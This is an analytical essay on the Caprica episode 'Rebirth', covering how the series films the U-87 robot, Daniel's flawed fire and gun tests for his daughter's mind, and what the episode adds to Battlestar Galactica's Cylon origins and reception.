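The producer David Eick admitted that filming the scenes both ways "does tax us greatly". According to *Another report from the Caprica panel* (2010), he thought it was worth it because a computer-generated robot can convey only so much feeling, and the series had an actress who could play the rest. Hameed compares *Caprica*, which peels back metal to show a girl, with the Terminator films, which peel back human skin to show an emotionless machine, and *Wall-E*, which gives its robot expressive eyes so that people will care about it. Jusino found it heartbreaking to watch Zoe trying to pull tiny wrists out of enormous restraints. Winston's ten-year-old thought the device was cool, but her husband thought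 it lacked finesse.

It is less clear whose view the shots of Torresani represent. Flick Filosopher points out that the other actors look up when they face the robot and down when they face her. Zoe sees the room from the height of the robot's head, so she can't be seeing people look down at her. The reviewer wonders whether Torresani would have to float in a long shot if the others looked up at her face instead. Belton notices the same problem when Daniel speaks to the robot and meets Torresani's eyes, although he can see only metal. Belton argues that this break with the usual rules of editing treats the robot and the girl as equals. A simpler explanation is that the shots show how Zoe feels, which is like a small teenager whose father is looking down at her.

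The device shows viewers that the U-87 has a mind by giving it the face of an attractive young actress. The characters have no way of finding this out. Belton complains more generally that television's artificial women are nearly always white and conventionally beautiful. Sympathy won this way is little guide to what anyone should believe about a real machine, since a director could just as easily cut from an empty robot to a weeping girl.

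Defenders of the device can reply that it lets the audience see a mistake while people are making it. Each cut back to the metal shows how little Drew sees. The later order to tear off an arm works in the same way. As Matthew Jones describes it in Strange Horizons, Daniel gives the command in "There Is Another Sky" to prove the robot's obedience, believing it can't feel pain, while viewers see a young woman preparing to pull off her own limb. The reply is a convincing defence of the drama, but it doesn't explain how Daniel could have discovered his mistake.

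### Daniel's tests

Daniel tries to find out whether Zoe is in the robot in the eighth episode, "Ghosts in the Machine", which Michael Taylor wrote and Wayne Rose directed. The dog has made him suspicious, so he talks to the robot as if she were in it. She responds only to direct commands. He has her take apart and reassemble a gun while he reminds her of a fire that burned down their house when the original Zoe was five. She slips once. Daniel tells her that she has a "tell", a poker term for an unconscious gesture that gives away a player's hand, and that she "as much as yelled" that she was there.

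Daniel then takes the robot outside, surrounds it with fire and orders it to stay where it is. According to Wiki Caprica's *Ghosts in the Machine*, Zoe could end the ordeal by walking out. She is terrified but stands still. Finally, Daniel puts a gun in the robot's hand and orders it to shoot the dog, Caesar. He has loaded the gun with blanks, so Caesar is unharmed, but when the robot fires, Daniel concludes that Zoe isn't there.

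Afterwards, in the virtual world, Zoe tells Lacy that the robot knew from the gun's weight that it held blanks, then corrects herself to say that she knew. She says she might have shot her father if the bullets had been real.

The fire test goes wrong because Daniel doesn't allow for Zoe wanting to hide. Suppose he starts out 80 per cent sure that she is in the robot. Without her, the robot will certainly obey his order to stand still. If he thinks that Zoe, with her fear of fire, would manage to stand still only one time in ten, then seeing the robot stand still should reduce his confidence to about 29 per cent. If he thinks she has good reason to hide and would manage it nine times in ten, he should still be 78 per cent sure. An obedient robot and a Zoe determined to hide would both stand still, so he can't learn much from seeing it. He has also explained which reaction would give her away,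 so she knows what to suppress.

Even if the robot had walked out of the flames, that might not have settled the question. Daniel could have taken it as a sign of Zoe, but an engineer could have called it a fault, as with Drew's finger.

The gun test is worse because it could work only if Zoe believed the bullets were real. In Reactor's *Caprica S1, Ep 8* (2010), Jusino asks why Daniel would use blanks when he ought to know what his own robot can detect. Jenkins notes later in the exchange that Daniel and Zoe each use private knowledge against the other. Daniel knows his daughter's childhood fears, and Zoe has access to the machine's information.

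Jenkins and Inverse both compare the tests to the one in *Blade Runner*, the film based on Philip K. Dick's novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?* In the film, an examiner asks disturbing questions and measures small involuntary reactions, such as changes in the eye, to find out whether someone is human or an artificial double. But the U-87's lens and metal face can't show such reactions. Belton sees the tell as evidence that the body can "talk" when the mind wants to keep quiet. That may be true of the first slip, but in the fire, the camera cuts between the blank robot and Torresani holding herself rigid, and Daniel learns nothing from the robot's body.

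Daniel is also testing for the wrong thing. Fear of fire and love of the dog are Zoe Graystone's traits, and a mind with neither could look like an empty machine in both tests. Winston suggests that the mind in the robot may be something new, and that the daughter Daniel wants no longer exists. She also writes that if being human means being able to feel for someone else's suffering, she is not certain Daniel qualifies. Jusino is gentler, pointing out that Daniel knew the fire would burn itself out and never put the dog in danger. But Daniel set the fire because he thought his daughter was in the robot, and he was counting on it to frighten her.

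The A.V. Club's reviewer thinks Daniel tortures Zoe because he needs her back. When the torture fails, he can at last begin to mourn, and he goes to watch the home movies Amanda had been watching.

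## What does the episode add to the origin of the Cylons?

The robot that Daniel tests is the first of the machines that will one day kill nearly everyone in his world. Viewers of *Battlestar Galactica* knew this when they watched "Rebirth", but the history of the Cylons they had learned from that series did not include Zoe Graystone.

In that history, the U-87 is the first Cylon only in the Twelve Colonies, the group of planets that includes Caprica. About 6,000 years before the attack that opens *Battlestar Galactica*, the Colonists' ancestors on the planet Kobol built thinking machines, which rebelled. Those machines developed flesh bodies and resurrection, which sends a dying person's mind into a new body. Their descendants settled on a planet called Earth and built robots of their own, which destroyed them some 4,000 years later. Five scientists, the "Final Five", survived because they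 had rediscovered resurrection. They set out to warn the Colonies but arrived in the middle of a war.

| Years before the attack | Event |
|---|---|
| 58 | Daniel puts Zoe's avatar into the U-87 |
| About 50 | The Cylons rebel, and a war of roughly ten years begins |
| 40 | The Final Five persuade the Cylons to accept an armistice, then help them make humanoid Cylons |
| 0 | The Cylons attack and kill billions; about 50,000 people escape |

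Zoe therefore accounts for only the earliest part of the Cylons' origin, though viewers have traced three traits of the later Cylons back to her: their belief in one God, their desire for human bodies, and their ability to survive death by moving their minds.

### One God

The Cylons' belief in one God began among the Centurions, the metal soldiers descended from the U-87. Weiss points out that the series ended without explaining how this belief arose. Davies-Stofka (2010) called this an extraordinary question and expected *Caprica* to answer it.

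In "Rebirth", Zoe passes nothing on to other Cylons. The company can't get her chip to work in any other robot, and it is Lacy who says "trinity", the religious word in Zoe's big scene. This complicates the obvious answer, which is that the first Cylon has the mind of a monotheist teenager. A commenter called Coolmoose, under Templeton's post, thought the pilot had settled the matter. Lamarche (2025), in *Monotheistic Ethics in Caprica*, also argues that the avatar keeps her maker's religious beliefs and forms the framework of the later Cylons.

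Later episodes contain some evidence that the other robots inherited something from Zoe. At an STO training camp on Gemenon, a soldier orders a Cylon to shoot a recruit. Lacy tells it to stop, and it obeys her. She then goes to the storeroom where the robots stand idle and asks for Zoe. A trace of Zoe's friendship would explain why the robots follow Lacy, but it wouldn't show that they share Zoe's faith.

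The finale shows how the Cylons might have acquired their monotheism. Clarice preaches to a congregation of Cylons in a virtual church. She tells them that they are God's children and humanity's equals, and prophesies that their belief will let them crush those who gave them life. Any machine intelligent enough to understand a sermon could become a monotheist this way, with or without Zoe's memories.

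Jane Espenson, who was running the series in its early stages, told Clayton Neuman of AMC in April 2009 that viewers would learn why the Centurions believed in one God, and that the belief "might not have come from a place of love and peace". That sounds more like Clarice than Zoe. In Televisionary's *Showrunner Jane Espenson Talks About "Caprica" Series* (2009), she described the rise of monotheism as central to the stories. Some characters would look to it to save Caprica, while others would look to science, the state or the old gods. Both interviews predate the series' production, so they are better evidence of the writers' intentions than of the finished series.

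Lamarche goes further, arguing that the Cylons' religious ethics of absolute good and evil lets them justify genocide. But the more religious humanoid Cylons aren't always more hostile to humans. The Leoben model is among the most religious and hopes for peace with humans, while Cavil, who wants to reduce humanity to near extinction, is openly sarcastic about God.

Jutta Wimmler's *Masters of Cyber-Religion* (2014) gives Zoe a more important role. Wimmler argues that God is real in *Caprica* and works through women, whose science is also religious, against a male science that claims to be purely rational. Her subtitle calls the female body God's "interface". "Rebirth" fits this reading fairly well, since Daniel can't make a second working Cylon, although his teenage daughter made a mind by herself. Weiss similarly traces the Cylons to both the father's mechanics and the daughter's information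 technology. A flashback in "Things We Lock Away" shows Zoe contributing to the mechanics too, since her childhood drawings influence the robot's design.

Nothing in "Rebirth" requires a god, however, and Zoe's body there looks male to her best friend. Templeton dreaded the divine explanation. He reasoned that if God arranged the whole history of the Cylons, God probably arranged Zoe's death too.

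### A body of flesh

Coolmoose also thought Zoe explained why the Cylons wanted human bodies. She had lost hers and hated its replacement, whereas an artificial mind built from nothing would have had no body to miss. "Rebirth" is the best evidence for this idea, because Zoe spends so much of the episode learning what her new body is like.

The history of the war also supports the argument. Before they made peace, the Centurions were already experimenting on captured humans to try to produce biological Cylons. The Final Five only gave them the means, so the desire must have come from somewhere else.

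The Cylons' desire for human bodies need not have come from Zoe. The Centurions would have had to inherit her unhappiness, and no scene shows that they did. Religion is another possible motive. In an essay on whether Cylons are persons, Robert Arp and Tracie Mahaffey quote a humanoid Cylon who says her people try so hard to have children because God commanded them to "be fruitful". Nor does every Cylon share Zoe's dislike of a metal body. Cavil resents his human one and complains that his makers could have given him far better senses.

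### A mind that moves

The case for Zoe as the source of resurrection is even weaker. Resurrection is thousands of years older than she is, and the Final Five brought it with them. Still, the transfer of her mind from the virtual world into a robot clearly resembles a Cylon waking in a new body.

Comparing Zoe's avatar with the humanoid Cylons is still useful. Amy Kind (2008) discusses two copies of the Number Eight model in *"I'm Sharon, But I'm A Different Sharon"*. Boomer serves on the warship *Galactica* and believes she is human until hidden programming makes her shoot her commander. Athena, another copy, falls in love with Boomer's co-pilot, Helo, and joins the human side. She remembers earning Boomer's pilot's wings but not the shooting.

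By Locke's memory test, Athena and Boomer would both be the young pilot who earned those wings. That would make them the same person, which they plainly aren't. Kind draws on Parfit to resolve this problem and concludes that some of Boomer survives as long as Athena does.

Zoe's avatar and the girl on the train are in much the same position as Athena and Boomer. But Athena got her memories through a system that all her people use and trust. Kind notes that Cylons never doubt that they will be the person who wakes up. When Athena learns that her daughter is alive on an enemy ship, she has Helo shoot her so she can wake up there.

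In "Rebirth", Zoe has one chip and one robot, so she has no such confidence. Athena also has other Eights who regard her as a sister, while Zoe has only Lacy.

A backup copy of Zoe's avatar exists, and it may pass through Amanda's hands in this episode. In "Blowback", Clarice obtains Zoe's infinity pin, which holds the backup. The pin is apparently the brooch that Ben's mother gives Amanda before the speech. Clarice wants to use the program to build a virtual heaven for dead believers. Her plan is much closer to Cylon resurrection than anything Zoe does in the laboratory, but it doesn't establish a link to it.

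### "Toasters"

"Rebirth" adds to the history of how humans treat Cylons. In *Battlestar Galactica*, people call the metal ones "toasters". Jenkins argues that Daniel's failure to see a human consciousness in the robot foreshadows this prejudice, the war, and the understanding that some humans and Cylons eventually reach.

Drew's attitude probably anticipates the prejudice against Cylons better than Daniel's does. His joke as he straps Zoe down has an ugly echo in the later series, where human officers abuse Cylon prisoners. Belton quotes one officer saying "you can't rape a machine" and cites the critic Roz Kaveney's reply that rape would be useless as a weapon against something with no feelings.

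The comparison is limited because Drew doesn't know that anyone is inside the U-87, while the officers have prisoners who talk, plead and weep. Arp and Mahaffey describe President Laura Roslin listening as a captured Cylon says that her love hurts as much as a human's. Roslin remarks that part of her world "just fell down". By then ignorance is no longer much of an excuse for the contempt, which continues anyway.

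### What doesn't fit

Nobody in *Battlestar Galactica* has heard of Zoe, which is odd if she was so important. Coolmoose asked why the Cylons weren't aware of their "Zoe heritage", and Templeton wondered why Joseph Adama wasn't infamous for his part in their creation. The Centurions are the most likely to remember her, but in the later series inhibitors restrict their higher functions, and Cavil reprograms other Cylons when it suits him. That could explain why she is forgotten, but it is more likely that the writers hadn't invented her yet. Moore and Eick had only loose ideas for a prequel in 2006, when Aubuchon, who didn't know about those ideas, proposed a film about artificial intelligence to Universal. *Caprica* grew out of their ideas and his proposal.

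Templeton also couldn't see why William Adama, the commander in *Battlestar Galactica*, was so tolerant of monotheists if they had murdered his mother and sister. The ending of *Caprica* resolves this objection. The boy William dies of a gunshot wound, and Joseph later has another son, also named William, who becomes the commander.

Templeton's most serious complaint is about Zoe herself. The Cylons were supposed to evolve before they rebelled, but in *Caprica* they seem to be "already born evolved". He had hoped to see machine intelligence develop and a society argue over whether its robots were slaves. Weiss also finds this unexpected, but sees it as a deliberate choice not to tell the usual story of steady progress from toaster to thinking machine.

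Templeton is right about the prototype, but the other 99,999 robots still have everything to learn. "Rebirth" leaves room for a story about them, though the writers spent most of the season on other stories.

### How Zoe's story ends

Zoe leaves the U-87 in "End of Line", the last episode before the mid-season break. The army has given Daniel a week to finish the project, and he orders Philomon to irradiate the chip. Zoe reveals herself, kills Philomon when he panics, and drives away in a stolen van. She crashes into a roadblock, wrecking the robot.

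Zoe's avatar appears in the virtual world, where she joins Tamara's avatar and neither of them can be killed. The robot appears once more, when Clarice and two of her husbands break into the Graystone house to murder Zoe's parents. The broken U-87 gets up, clubs Nestor to death with its own damaged arm, and identifies itself as Zoe. Nestor had told Lacy in "Rebirth" that a great program can outlive its author.

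In the finale, "Apotheosis", Daniel uses Cylons to stop an STO attack on a crowded stadium, and Zoe destroys Clarice's virtual heaven. A closing montage shows later events. People put up a monument to the Cylons who saved the stadium and give Cylons the jobs nobody wants, but most still think of them as tools. Lacy has become head of the monotheist church on Gemenon. Clarice preaches her sermon, with Zoe in the congregation. Finally, Daniel and Amanda finish a human-looking body for their daughter, and she rises from a pool very like the tanks in which later Cylons wake.

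This creates a new problem because it puts a flesh-bodied Cylon in the Colonies years before the Final Five arrive. Gizmodo's *Caprica season 2 would have seen Zoe Graystone meeting one of the Final Five* reports executive producer Kevin Murphy's solution for the second season, from his interview with *Caprica Times*. The story would have jumped forward about five years. Zoe would have been the first "skin job", the later slang for a humanoid Cylon, and would have carried out secret missions for Duram while Daniel paid to keep her existence quiet.

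Murphy also planned to explain how she got the body. Her parents can't make one that looks natural, and Zoe retreats in frustration into the virtual world. She follows a strange vision far beyond the known network to a fishing village, where she finds Galen Tyrol sitting at the end of a pier. He is one of the Final Five, who keep their minds active in a simulation during their long voyage. He gives her a fishing lure that is the missing piece of code.

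The plan would have repaired the timeline but made Zoe somewhat less important to the Cylons' origin than the finale suggests, because she would have received the secret of the humanoid body from the Final Five. Gizmodo liked the plan for a different reason, which was that Zoe would have had to go on a quest to create herself instead of waiting for her parents to do it.

### A successor to *Battlestar Galactica*

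Moore said that he and his colleagues had designed everything about *Caprica* to avoid repeating the earlier series. He and the network believed that the war in space had kept many women from watching it. Espenson warned fans in the Televisionary interview that anyone who came for space battles would find "a different show".

Critics were divided over the episode. The A.V. Club's reviewer gave "Rebirth" an A- and enjoyed seeing more of this world and its people. Hameed found it a let-down after the pilot, with too many storylines for an hour. Winston also thought it slow, but liked it more each day. A disappointed fan wrote on Templeton's blog that *Caprica* felt like the last season of *Battlestar Galactica*, and began to wonder whether that show's admired early seasons had been the exception.

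"Rebirth" drew 1.41 million American viewers, down from 1.60 million for the pilot. Three weeks later the audience fell below a million for the first time, and by "Things We Lock Away" in October it was 720,000. Syfy cancelled the series on 27 October 2010 and took the last five episodes, in which Zoe gets her human body, off its schedule. The Canadian channel Space showed them as scheduled. In the United States they came out on DVD in December, and Syfy ran all five on the evening of 4 January 2011.
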